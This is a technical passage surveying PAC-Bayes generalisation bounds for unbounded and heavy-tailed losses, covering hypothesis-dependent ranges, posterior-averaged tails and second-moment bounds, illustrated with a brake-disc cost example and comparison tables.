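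Estimating these parameters from the sample does not remove the assumption. Suppose that, besides the ordinary errors, one disc in 100,000 causes an accident that costs 10 million euros. About 99% of samples of 1,000 discs contain no such accident. On those samples, every estimate of σ is the same as if accidents were impossible, and the manufacturer might well arrive at 100 euros. Yet the accidents add 100 euros per disc to the expected cost, far more than the 11.3 euros the bound allows for. The behaviour of the CGF near λ = 0 shows that a valid σ² can't be smaller than the variance of the loss, so any valid σ is at least 31,600 euros. Even with the ideal λ, that value would give an added term of more than 2,700 euros.

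If the losses in the sample vary far more than a proposed σ allows, the engineers should discard that σ. But a sample that is consistent with σ = 100 is almost equally consistent with σ = 31,600, so the engineers have to choose between them using what they know about brakes.

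## Ranges and tails that depend on the hypothesis

A single σ has to suit the worst hypothesis in the class. For regression weights in a ball, σ was 21 times larger than the best weights required. Several researchers have therefore given each hypothesis its own range or tail function. The proof then has to average these functions over the prior or the posterior. The choice matters because the user fixes the prior without knowing which hypotheses are bad, whereas the posterior can put little weight on them.

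### The HYPE condition

*PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2021) defines a condition called HYPE, for "hypothesis-dependent range". A non-negative loss ℓ satisfies it if every hypothesis h has a finite number K(h) such that ℓ(h, z) ≤ K(h) for every example z. K(h) must not depend on the data, but it may be unbounded across hypotheses.

They write the free parameter as a power of the sample size, nλ = n^α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q then satisfies

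$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n^\alpha}+\frac{1}{n^\alpha}\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[\exp\left(\frac{K(h)^2}{2n^{1-2\alpha}}\right)\right]$$

The exponent in the last term is nλ²K(h)²/2 in the usual notation. The bound follows from the standard proof once this exponent limits the logarithm of the exponential moment for each fixed h. The preprint, Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2020), *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, derives the limit from an inequality for self-bounding functions:

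1. Fix h and let Z be the sum over the sample of 1 − ℓ(h, z)/K(h). Each summand lies between 0 and 1, and λn(L(h) − L̂(h)) equals λK(h)(Z − E[Z]).
2. A function of the sample is (a, b)-self-bounding if removing any one example lowers it by between 0 and 1, and if these reductions add up to at most a times the function plus b. Removing an example from Z takes away exactly its own summand, so the reductions add up to Z. Since Z is at most n, they are also at most Z/3 + 2n/3. Z is therefore self-bounding with a = 1/3 and b = 2n/3.
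3. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart proved in 2009 that the CGF of such a function at s is at most (aE[Z] + b)s²/2 when a = 1/3, for every positive s. (Larger values of a put a limit on s.) Because E[Z] is at most n, this is at most ns²/2.
4. Setting s = λK(h) gives nλ²K(h)²/2.

The published version replaces this argument with Hoeffding's lemma, applied to each example, and gets the same result. It places the centred loss ℓ(h, z) − L(h) in the interval from −K(h) to K(h), which has width 2K(h). But the loss lies between 0 and K(h), and subtracting a constant doesn't widen its range, so the width is only K(h). Hoeffding's lemma then gives nλ²K(h)²/8, and the 2 in the theorem can become an 8. This is equivalent to halving K(h) for every hypothesis. If K is constant and λ is optimal, it halves the whole added term.

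Haddouche and colleagues also require the prior and the posterior to have the same support. This would rule out a truncated Gaussian posterior under a Gaussian prior. The restriction is unnecessary, because the Donsker–Varadhan inequality requires only that the posterior put no weight where the prior has none.

### What the prior has to exclude

The last term of the bound is the prior average of a quantity that grows exponentially with K(h)². For this average to stay small, the prior weight of hypotheses with large K must fall at least as fast as exp(−nλ²K²/8), if the constant in the exponent is taken to be 8.

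Suppose that the brake manufacturer's tests A, B and C reject every disc with a visible crack, so their wrong verdicts cost at most 1,000 euros. Test D sometimes passes a cracked disc, and its wrong verdicts can cost 10,000 euros. As before, the sample has 1,000 discs, δ is 0.05, and the posterior puts 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. If the prior gives A, B and C a weight of 1/3 each and leaves out D, the added term is 42 euros with the ideal λ. If the prior gives each of the four tests a weight of 1/4, the added term is 357 euros, although the posterior never uses D. Using a common maximum of 10,000 euros for all four tests would give 434 euros, which is not much worse than 357.

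Even if D has a prior weight of one in a million, the added term is about 121 euros. D's prior weight would have to be around 10⁻¹⁵⁰ for it to have no noticeable influence at the λ that suits the other tests.

### Linear regression

The worked example of Haddouche and colleagues is linear regression with absolute error. The inputs x have length at most B, and the outcomes y lie between −C and C. For weights w, the triangle inequality gives

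$$|\langle w,x\rangle-y|\;\le\;B\|w\|+C\;=\;K(w)$$

No single bound holds for every w, because w can be arbitrarily long, but anyone who knows B and C can compute K(w). Haddouche and colleagues present this ease of checking as an advantage over tail assumptions, whose parameters the user would have to know from elsewhere.

As with squared error, a Gaussian prior has to be narrow enough for the prior average to be finite. The exponential in the bound grows as exp(B²‖w‖²/(2n^{1−2α})), so the prior variance σ_π² of each weight must satisfy

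$$\sigma_\pi^2\;<\;\frac{n^{1-2\alpha}}{B^2}$$

The constant 8 would quadruple this limit. With α = 1/2, the limit no longer depends on the sample size, and every added term shrinks as 1/√n if the KL divergence stays fixed. The bound for squared error with Gaussian data could not converge under such a prior.

For σ_π² equal to a fraction t of the limit and at least six dimensions, Haddouche and colleagues bound the prior average explicitly. After a small simplification, the terms added to the empirical risk in d dimensions are

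$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta}{n^\alpha}+\frac{C^2}{2(1-t)n^{1-\alpha}}+\frac{d}{n^\alpha}\left[\ln\left(1+C\sqrt{\frac{t}{2(1-t)n^{1-2\alpha}}}\right)+\frac12\ln\frac{1}{1-t}\right]$$

For a fixed t, the last term is proportional to the number of dimensions.

They evaluated this formula on synthetic data with 10 and 50 dimensions. They drew the true weights w* and the inputs from Gaussians with standard deviation 5, truncated to [−10, 10] in each coordinate, and set the outcome to √⟨w*, x⟩. Both B and C are then 10√d. They do not specify the outcome for the inputs whose inner product with w* is negative, about half of the total. The prior used t = 1/2. The posterior was a Gaussian around the fitted weights, with a variance chosen to minimise the bound.

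The results are two plotted curves, whose scale can be calculated from the formula. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the terms that do not involve the posterior add up to at least 2.9 in 10 dimensions and 15.9 in 50, whatever α is. In 50 dimensions, always predicting zero would give an average loss of about 10 where the outcome is defined, so the bound is vacuous by the fallback test at that sample size. Replacing 2 by 8 halves both minimums.

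Haddouche and colleagues concede that their bound "might not be tight". They point out that no linear predictor fits a square root well, that the error increases with the dimension, and that the risk itself may therefore be large. They describe computing numerical values without a bounded loss as a significant first step and believe they are the first to attempt it, but *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* included a plot of a bound for an unbounded regression loss in 2016.

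The plotted values are also slightly too low, because Haddouche and colleagues chose the best of 9 or 17 values of α after seeing the data. A union bound over the grid would add 2.2 or 2.8 to the KL divergence. They also let α depend on the data in a classification experiment with a loss of 0 or 1, where they compute it from the KL divergence of the posterior and report a bound below 10%.

### Softening the loss

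Haddouche and colleagues replace the loss with a softened version to control the exponential term under any prior. The user picks a threshold s in advance. Losses up to s stay the same, and larger losses are reduced, for example by capping them at s or letting them grow only as a square root. In general, the softened loss is sψ(ℓ/s), where ψ is non-decreasing, equals the identity between 0 and 1, and never exceeds it above 1. The softened loss of hypothesis h is at most sψ(K(h)/s), which replaces K(h) in the exponential term. With a cap at s, the exponential is at most exp(s²/(2n^{1−2α})) for every hypothesis, so any Gaussian prior can be used.

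The bound then applies to the softened risk, and getting back to the true risk adds

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[K(h)\,\mathbf{1}\{K(h)\ge s\}\big]$$

Softening changes nothing for a hypothesis with K(h) below the threshold s. For the others, it lowers the risk by at most K(h) times the probability that the loss reaches s. Haddouche and colleagues replace this unknown probability with 1, which they describe as a crude step. The resulting correction term is the posterior average of K(h), with values below s counted as zero.

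In the brake example, a cap just above 1,000 euros carries no penalty, because the posterior uses only tests A and B. The cap also limits how much test D affects the prior average. With a prior weight of 1/4 on every test, the added term falls from 357 to 43 euros.

The method fails if every useful hypothesis has a high maximum loss. Suppose A and B can also cause the rare 10-million-euro accidents that add 100 euros per disc to the expected cost. The bound then includes a term based on the full 10 million euros. A larger sample does not reduce this term, because it depends only on the posterior and the threshold. Haddouche and colleagues leave open which softening function gives the smallest bound.

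### Averaging the tails under the posterior

Test D caused trouble because HYPE averages over the prior. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, object that K(h) therefore cannot help a learner find a better posterior: the term is the same for every Q. Their bound averages the separate CGFs Λ_h under the posterior instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

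$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\inf_{\lambda}\left\{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac n\delta}{\lambda(n-1)}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\Lambda_h(\lambda)]}{\lambda}\right\}$$

The bound also lets the user choose the exact best λ after seeing the data, without a grid, but the n inside the logarithm makes the bound looser.

The proof puts all hypotheses on a common scale before it changes the measure. Let Λ*_h be the convex conjugate of Λ_h. By the Cramér–Chernoff bound, nΛ*_h(L(h) − L̂(h)) exceeds any c ≥ 0 with probability at most e^(−c). This holds for every hypothesis, however its losses behave, so the rescaled gap is never more spread out than an exponential variable with mean 1. For any m below n, the expectation of exp(mΛ*_h(L(h) − L̂(h))) is therefore at most n/(n − m). The change of measure and Markov's inequality then give

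$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\Lambda^*_h(L(h)-\hat L(h))\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac{n}{n-m}}{m}$$

and m = n − 1 produces the ln n. By the definition of the conjugate, λ(L(h) − L̂(h)) is at most Λ*_h(L(h) − L̂(h)) + Λ_h(λ) for every λ. Averaging over Q and dividing by λ completes the proof. The parameter λ appears only after the probabilistic step, so all values of λ share the same set of samples on which the bound can fail.

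If σ is the same for every hypothesis, the theorem reduces to a bound like those of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. With σ = 100 euros, the brake manufacturer's added term is 14.6 euros, compared with 15.3 and 11.3 euros under their two theorems. For a sample of this size, the new bound is lower than both when the KL divergence exceeds about 14.

The theorem is more useful when the hypotheses differ. Casado and colleagues assume a separate function ψ(h, λ) above each Λ_h(λ), and the posterior average of ψ(h, λ) takes the place of the CGF term. If the loss of hypothesis h is sub-Gaussian with its own parameter σ(h), optimising λ gives

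$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\sigma(h)^2]\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac n\delta}{n-1}}$$

A loss that satisfies HYPE qualifies with σ(h) = K(h)/2. For the four brake tests with equal prior weights, the added term is then 73 euros, compared with 357 under the HYPE theorem. The manufacturer also doesn't have to guess the ideal λ. Fixing m = 850 in advance, instead of 999, would lower the added term to 58 euros.

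Averaging under the posterior can also be worse, but the posterior average exceeds the corresponding prior term by at most KL(Q‖P)/(λn). This follows from applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to nψ(h, λ). Apart from the logarithmic term, switching to the posterior average therefore adds at most a second copy of the KL term.

For a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the bound has probabilities proportional to

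$$P(h)\exp\big(-(n-1)\lambda\hat L(h)-(n-1)\psi(h,\lambda)\big)$$

This posterior differs from the ordinary Gibbs posterior in that a hypothesis with heavy tails loses weight even if it made no costly error in the sample. The user must still supply ψ. If tests A and B can both cause a 10-million-euro accident, and the manufacturer knows nothing about the accident's probability, then K(h) is 10 million for both and the added term is 731,000 euros. Separate ranges help only if at least one useful decision rule has a low worst-case loss.

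### How much trained networks differ

Casado and colleagues measured how much the tails of neural networks vary within one architecture. They used a small version of InceptionV3, an image classifier with about 1.8 million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network without regularisation, one with a penalty on the squared length of its weight vector, and one on randomly reshuffled labels. A fourth network had all its weights set to zero. They estimated the following quantities on the test images.

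| | Standard | Regularised | Random labels | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 84.3% | 86.6% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Mean log-loss | 0.65 | 0.49 | 5.52 | 2.30 |
| Variance of log-loss | 3.58 | 2.21 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Length of weight vector | 304 | 200 | 311 | 0 |
| Mean squared input gradient | 839 | 519 | 4,112 | 0 |

All three trained networks fit their training labels almost perfectly. Because σ² can't be smaller than the variance, a single σ² for the whole class would have to be at least 12.6, the variance for a network that nobody would use. For a posterior concentrated near the regularised network, σ² might be as low as 2.21. The common value would then make the added term at least 2.4 times as large.

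In practice the user doesn't know each network's CGF, so Casado and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is the length of the weight vector θ. They assume that the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights never exceeds some M, and that the zero network has the same loss on every example. The loss of a network then stays within √M‖θ‖ of that constant, and Hoeffding's lemma gives ψ(θ, λ) = Mλ²‖θ‖²/2. (The paper has an intermediate inequality with a constant four times larger, but its final bound matches this one.) The result is

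$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{2M\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\|\theta\|^2\big]\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac n\delta}{n-1}}$$

This supports the common practice of penalising long weight vectors, but the bound is loose on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, the added term for the standard network is at least 7.1, even if we ignore the KL divergence, while the zero network has a log-loss of 2.30. Length is also a poor guide to the tail here. The standard and random-label networks have weight vectors of almost the same length, but their variances differ by a factor of 3.5.

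The other substitute is the input gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the image changes slightly. Casado and colleagues assume that, for some constant ρ and every λ > 0,

$$\Lambda_h(\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{\rho\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(h,x)\|^2\big]$$

The bound is then the sub-Gaussian one with ρ times the mean squared gradient in place of σ(h)². A second version uses gradients measured on the sample. It requires a known upper limit on the squared gradient and adds a correction for the sampling error.

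They justify the assumption by log-Sobolev inequalities, which relate the fluctuations of a function to its gradient, and state that it holds whenever the data distribution is strictly log-concave, such as a Gaussian. This claim is too strong, because a log-Sobolev inequality leads to an average gradient that gives extra weight to examples with low loss. The plain average is an upper limit on this weighted average only if gradients are not systematically larger on those examples. For instance, a loss that is constant except for a steep dip in a rare region violates the assumption even for Gaussian data. Log-loss usually behaves better, because its gradient is small when the network is confidently right.

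The measurements fit the assumption with ρ of about 0.005. For small λ, the required ρ is the variance divided by the mean squared gradient. This ratio is 0.0043 for both the standard and the regularised network and 0.0031 for the random-label network. With ρ = 0.005 and a KL divergence of 1,000, the added term near the regularised network would be about 0.32. The bound would be informative, but it depends on a constant that Casado and colleagues checked on only three trained networks, using test data.

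### A constant for each prior

The HYPE theorem cannot handle ordinary deep networks with Gaussian priors. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* that cross-entropy satisfies the condition only if both the inputs and the model are bounded. Bounded inputs are enough for the condition itself, since each network with finite weights then has a finite maximum loss. But in a network with two or more layers, the maximum loss can grow as the product of the layers' weights. Its square then grows faster than the squared length of the weight vector, which makes the prior average of the exponential infinite under any Gaussian prior.

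Zhang and colleagues keep the average over the prior but let the tail constant depend on which prior the learner uses. For a range of λ from λ₁ to λ₂, they define

$$\kappa(P)=\sup_{\lambda_1\le\lambda\le\lambda_2}\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(L(h)-\ell(h,z))}\right]$$

and add λκ(P) to the usual KL term. A narrow prior around the initial weights covers fewer bad networks and has a smaller κ. Keeping λ away from zero also reduces κ, but it prevents the bound from converging. In their experiments λ₁ is 0.5, so the bound exceeds the empirical risk by at least κ(P)/2, whatever the sample size.

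Their training method adjusts the prior's variance and the posterior together. A separate theorem accounts for the prior's dependence on the data, with a penalty that stays small if the prior has few adjustable parameters. On CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network, a sub-Gaussian bound and a general CGF bound were still 5.17 and 5.08 after minimisation, above the untrained network's test loss of 2.30. Test accuracy was 85.5% with the new bound and about 78.5% with the other two.

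These accuracies don't show that the bound is valid. The definition of κ averages the moment of a single example over the prior, which is the same defect as in the 2016 sub-gamma theorem. Suppose this moment is 1 for half the prior weight and 1.1 for the other half. For 1,000 examples, the definition then allows for a moment of about e⁴⁹, but the correct value is about e⁹⁵.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate κ from the training data, using only ten networks drawn from the prior. Ten draws can easily miss the rare networks that dominate an exponential average. When minimising the bound leaves some training errors, a further stage of training reduces the empirical loss without regard to the bound. The method therefore does not certify the risk of the networks it trains, though it may be a good way to train them.

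### A bound for one fixed predictor

Lemire Paquin and colleagues used hypothesis-dependent ranges in June 2026 to bound the risk of a single predictor, the one at the posterior mean w̄, instead of a random draw from Q. Their starting point is an identity:

$$L(\bar w)=\hat L(\bar w)+\big[L(Q)-\hat L(Q)\big]+\Big[\big(L(\bar w)-L(Q)\big)-\big(\hat L(\bar w)-\hat L(Q)\big)\Big]$$

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference between how much the loss changes on new data and on the sample when the random predictor is replaced by its mean. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound this bracket for all posterior means within a fixed radius, provided that neither the loss nor its gradient changes too abruptly. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality already gives L(w̄) ≤ L(Q), but the resulting bound includes L̂(Q) − L̂(w̄), which need not vanish as the sample grows.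 In their bound, every term added to L̂(w̄) shrinks as 1/√n if the KL divergence stays fixed.

For the first bracket they apply Hoeffding's lemma to each hypothesis, as HYPE does, with two changes. They subtract the loss of the zero prediction, so the outcome limit C disappears from the exponential and enters only through a separate term. They also choose a smaller λ, which keeps the logarithm of the prior average below 1/2. For absolute error in linear regression, the terms added to the randomised predictor's empirical risk are

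$$\frac{B\sigma_\pi\sqrt{d+1}}{\sqrt n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta+\frac12\right]+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac2\delta}{2n}}$$

Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe the square-root dependence on d as an improvement over the linear dependence in the HYPE bound, but √(d + 1) now also multiplies the KL divergence. The table compares the added terms for the 50-dimensional experiment, with 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a prior standard deviation of 0.083. The posterior and prior have the same variance, so the KL divergence comes entirely from the difference between their means.

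| Bound | KL = 0 | KL = 40 | KL = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddouche and colleagues, as published | 15.9 | 19.2 | 32.5 |
| The same with 8 in place of 2 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 16.3 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 2.7 | 19.6 | 86.9 |
| Casado and colleagues, with σ(h) = K(h)/2 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 20.2 |

The 2026 bound is best only while the posterior stays close to the prior. Averaging K(h)² under the posterior works better at moderate distances. At a KL divergence of 200, the posterior has moved to longer weight vectors, which have larger ranges, and the corrected HYPE bound is lower. The same method extends to deep networks if the vector entering the last layer has a known maximum length, because the range then depends only on the last layer's weights.

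## Using only a finite second moment

Bounds with hypothesis-dependent ranges or tails still require a maximum loss or a tail function for each hypothesis. For nonnegative losses, an upper limit on the second moment (the expected squared loss) can replace either requirement. The loss may then be unbounded, with an upper tail too heavy for any exponential moment to be finite.

### Only one tail matters

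In the earlier brake example, an accident costs 10 million euros and happens to one disc in 100,000, so the risk is 100 euros per disc. About 99% of 1,000-disc samples contain no accident, and their average cost is 100 euros too low. Most of the others contain one accident, which makes the average 9,900 euros too high. An average of non-negative losses can fall short of the risk by at most the risk itself, but it can exceed the risk by any amount. Only a shortfall can make an upper bound on the risk false, since an excess makes the bound too high, and perhaps useless, but still correct.

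The exponential moment has the same asymmetry. For a fixed hypothesis and independent examples,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda n(L(h)-\hat L(h))}\right]=e^{\lambda nL(h)}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda\ell(h,z)}\right]\right)^n$$

The variable inside the last expectation lies between 0 and 1, however heavy the upper tail of the loss. We must still show that this expectation is small enough to offset most of the factor exp(λnL(h)).

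### The second-moment bound

Rivasplata and colleagues do this with an elementary inequality. For every x ≥ 0,

$$e^{-x}\;\le\;1-x+\frac{x^2}{2}$$

Both sides equal 1 at x = 0, and the right-hand side minus the left has derivative x − 1 + e^(−x), which is never negative. Write M(h) for the second moment E[ℓ(h, z)²]. Setting x = λℓ(h, z), taking expectations and using 1 + u ≤ e^u gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda\ell(h,z)}\right]\;\le\;1-\lambda L(h)+\frac{\lambda^2M(h)}{2}\;\le\;e^{-\lambda L(h)+\lambda^2M(h)/2}$$

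The factors containing L(h) cancel, and the exponential moment of the whole sample is at most exp(nλ²M(h)/2). If a number M is at least as large as M(h) for every hypothesis, the standard proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda M}{2}$$

For a fixed KL divergence, the best λ is √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(nM)), and the two added terms then sum to

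$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}$$

This is the sub-Gaussian bound with M in place of σ². Every non-negative loss with a finite second moment is therefore sub-Gaussian in its lower tail, which is the tail that matters here, even if its upper tail has no exponential moment. The theorems that remove λ apply unchanged. If the manufacturer can justify a root-mean-square cost of at most 100 euros, so that M is 10,000 square euros, the added terms are the same as for σ = 100, but the engineers now have to defend only a bound on the mean squared cost.

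The second moment is at least as large as the variance, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that it can be much larger. If every loss lies between 990 and 1,010 euros, the variance is at most 100 square euros, but the second moment is about a million. Subtracting the known minimum of 990 euros from every loss reduces M to at most 400. The difference is smaller for squared error with Gaussian residuals of variance v, where the second moment is 3v² and the variance is 2v², so the added term is only 22% larger than with the smallest valid σ.

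When a costly outcome is rare, √M is almost equal to the lower limit for any valid σ. The accidents above contribute 10⁹ square euros to the second moment, so the added term is again about 2,700 euros. With Hoeffding's lemma and a maximum of 10 million euros, it would be 434,000 euros.

The user has to supply M, which already limits the risk L(h) to at most √M by Jensen's inequality. The sample improves on this limit only if n is larger than 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) and the empirical risk is low enough. The facts that justify M may also limit the risk more directly. If the manufacturer knows that accidents happen to at most one disc in 100,000 and cost at most 10 million euros each, then accidents add at most 100 euros to the expected cost. The second-moment bound based on the same two facts allows 2,700 euros for them.

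### Which hypotheses M has to cover

Rivasplata and colleagues define M as the supremum of M(h) over all hypotheses and say it is finite for sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses. Each M(h) is finite for such losses, but the supremum may not be. For example, in the regression with Gaussian residuals, M(h) is 3v_w², which has no upper bound across hypotheses.

A small change to the proof removes the supremum. Before changing the measure, we subtract each hypothesis's own term nλ²M(h)/2 from λn(L(h) − L̂(h)), instead of nλ²M/2. The difference has an exponential moment of at most 1 for every h, so the average of this moment over the prior is also at most 1. The bound then contains the posterior average of M(h) in place of M.

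Suppose that test D has a root-mean-square cost of 1,000 euros, while A and B have 100. With the ideal λ, the added term is 87 euros if the bound uses the supremum of M(h), but 8.7 euros if it uses the posterior average, because the posterior puts no weight on D. The user must still fix λ in advance, or apply the theorem of Casado and colleagues with ψ(h, λ) = λ²M(h)/2, which raises the added term from 8.7 to 14.6 euros. Either way, the user needs an upper limit on M(h) only for the hypotheses on which the posterior puts weight.

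### Measuring part of the second moment on the sample

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, replace part of the unknown second moment with a measured one. Their inequality applies to any function of independent variables, which need not have the same distribution. It limits the function's deviation from its mean by how much the function changes when a fresh copy replaces one variable. For the empirical risk, the squared changes add up to

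$$V(h)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\big(\ell(h,z_k)-\ell(h,z')\big)^2\right]$$

where z_k is an example from the sample and the expectation is over a fresh example z′. They call V semi-empirical because it depends on both the sample and the unknown distribution. Expanding the square and dropping the cross term, which is never positive for non-negative losses, gives

$$V(h)\;\le\;\frac{\hat M(h)+M(h)}{n}$$

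where M̂(h) is the average squared loss on the sample.

Rivasplata (2021), in *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári*, gives a streamlined proof. For the empirical risk it goes as follows:

1. Let D = ℓ(h, z′) − ℓ(h, z_k). Its average over z′ is L(h) − ℓ(h, z_k). By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of exp(λ(L(h) − ℓ(h, z_k)) − λ²E[D²]/2), where E averages over z′ only, is at most that of exp(λD − λ²D²/2).
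2. Exchanging z′ and z_k turns D into −D without changing the distribution. We can therefore average over the two signs. Since (e^(λD) + e^(−λD))/2 is at most e^(λ²D²/2), the expectation is at most 1.
3. Multiplying over the examples shows that exp(s(L(h) − L̂(h)) − s²V(h)/2) has an expectation of at most 1, for every real number s.
4. After the change of measure, averaging over s with Gaussian weights eliminates s and introduces a constant y > 0, which the user fixes in advance. Markov's inequality completes the proof.

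Step 2 works without any assumption about moments, because the squared difference D² offsets the exponential for every value of D.

The original theorem multiplies a logarithm of V by ln(1/δ). *A sharper version*, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), avoids this and holds for all posteriors at once. With V(Q) for the posterior average of V(h), it is

$$|L(Q)-\hat L(Q)|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\big(V(Q)+y\big)\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\frac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{V(Q)}{y}\Big)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}$$

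Unlike the second-moment bound, this inequality limits the error in both directions. If a few very large losses push the sample average far above the risk, they also increase M̂(h), which widens the bound.

The measured part, M̂, does not help if the user only wants an upper bound on risk. Replacing V with its upper limit turns the factor 2V into 2(M̂ + M)/n, which is at least as large as the 2M/n in the one-sided bound. Keeping V itself can give a tighter bound when the variance is less than half the second moment, because V is close to twice the variance divided by n on a typical sample. But the user then needs to know the variance. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári also prove a fully empirical bound, with the whole second moment computed from the sample, but only for bounded losses.

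Their general inequality is fairly loose even for bounded losses. For losses between 0 and 1, it replaces McAllester's ln(2√n) with a constant but has a larger factor in front. With it, the added term in the error-rate bound for the brake tests would be 0.139 instead of 0.063.

### A case where the second moment is known

Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new decision rule would have done. For example, the owner of a website that chose offers at random might consider a rule with different probabilities. Each recorded visit receives a weight W, the probability of the recorded offer under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. These weights can be very large, but the owner knows both rules and so can calculate E[W²] exactly. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use this second moment to bound the new rule's value from below when rewards lie between 0 and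 1.

Their estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so they have to show that the sum is not too small. The weights are non-negative with mean 1, and the one-sided argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_{k=1}^nW_k\;\ge\;n-\sqrt{2n\,\mathbb{E}[W^2]\ln\frac1\delta}$$

For example, if the new rule always makes an offer that the old one made once in 1,000 visits, each weight is either 0 or 1,000, and E[W²] is 1,000. With 100,000 visits and δ = 0.05, the sum is at least about 75,500. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of 1,000, allows for a shortfall of 387,000, so its lower bound is negative and therefore useless. The usual alternative is to cap the weights, but this biases the estimate, and the user has to choose the cap.

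### A theorem without a free parameter

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a second-moment bound with neither λ nor y. They define

$$\sigma_n^2=\hat M(Q)+2M(Q)+1,\qquad \xi'(n)=2en(n+1)^2\ln(en)$$

where M̂(Q) and M(Q) are posterior averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior for which σ_n²KL(Q‖P) is at most n satisfies

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{2}{\sqrt6}\sqrt{\sigma_n^2\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\xi'(n)}{\delta}}{n}}$$

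For other posteriors, the theorem bounds the risk only by its largest possible value, which may be infinite. The proof starts from a martingale bound with a fixed λ and divides the possible outcomes into slices, as in their sub-Gaussian theorems. Here each slice specifies both the KL divergence and the second moment, rounded up to whole numbers, because the best λ depends on both. The 1 in σ_n² comes from this rounding.

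Adding 1 to a squared loss makes the theorem depend on the unit of currency. If the brake manufacturer counts in euros and both second moments are 10,000, then σ_n² is 30,001 and the condition fails. The added term is 23.8 euros if the manufacturer counts in units of ten euros, and 27.5 euros if it counts in units of a hundred euros.

They describe this theorem as more general than their theorem for losses with a bounded CGF because it requires only one moment. For non-negative losses, however, λ²M/2 is an upper bound on the CGF that the other theorem uses, so that theorem applies too. The table compares the results for 1,000 discs, a KL divergence of 0.78, δ = 0.05, and sample and expected second moments of 10,000 square euros each.

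| Bound | Added term in euros |
|---|---|
| Rivasplata and colleagues, ideal λ | 8.7 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, CGF theorem for every KL divergence | 11.3 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, sharper version with y = 2 | 14.8 |
| The same with y = 1/n² | 22.1 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, second-moment theorem in units of ten euros | 23.8 |

The first row requires a lucky choice of λ, and the third requires a good guess at V, which here is 20 square euros. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest y = 1/n² for users without such a guess. Almost all of the excess in the last row comes from the logarithm of ξ′(n)/δ, which is 27.5, compared with 5.6 for the corresponding logarithm in the CGF theorem.

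### Losses with infinite variance

Some heavy-tailed losses have a finite mean but an infinite second moment. Suppose a cost is always at least 10 euros and exceeds any larger amount t with probability (10/t)^1.6. Its mean is about 27 euros, but its moments are finite only for orders below 1.6. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) assumes only that the moment of order 1 + ε is bounded, for some ε between 0 and 1. It proves uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap between risk and empirical risk, and these bounds shrink as n^(−ε/(1+ε)).

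The rate follows from a variant of the same elementary inequality. Let p = 1 + ε. For every x ≥ 0,

$$e^{-x}\;\le\;1-x+\frac{x^p}{p}$$

The right-hand side minus the left has derivative x^(p−1) − 1 + e^(−x). For x up to 1, x^(p−1) is at least x, and for larger x it is at least 1, so the derivative is never negative. If M_p is an upper limit on E[ℓ(h, z)^p] for every hypothesis, the earlier steps give a CGF of at most λ^p M_p/p. Inserting this into the standard proof produces

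$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda^{\varepsilon}M_p}{1+\varepsilon}$$

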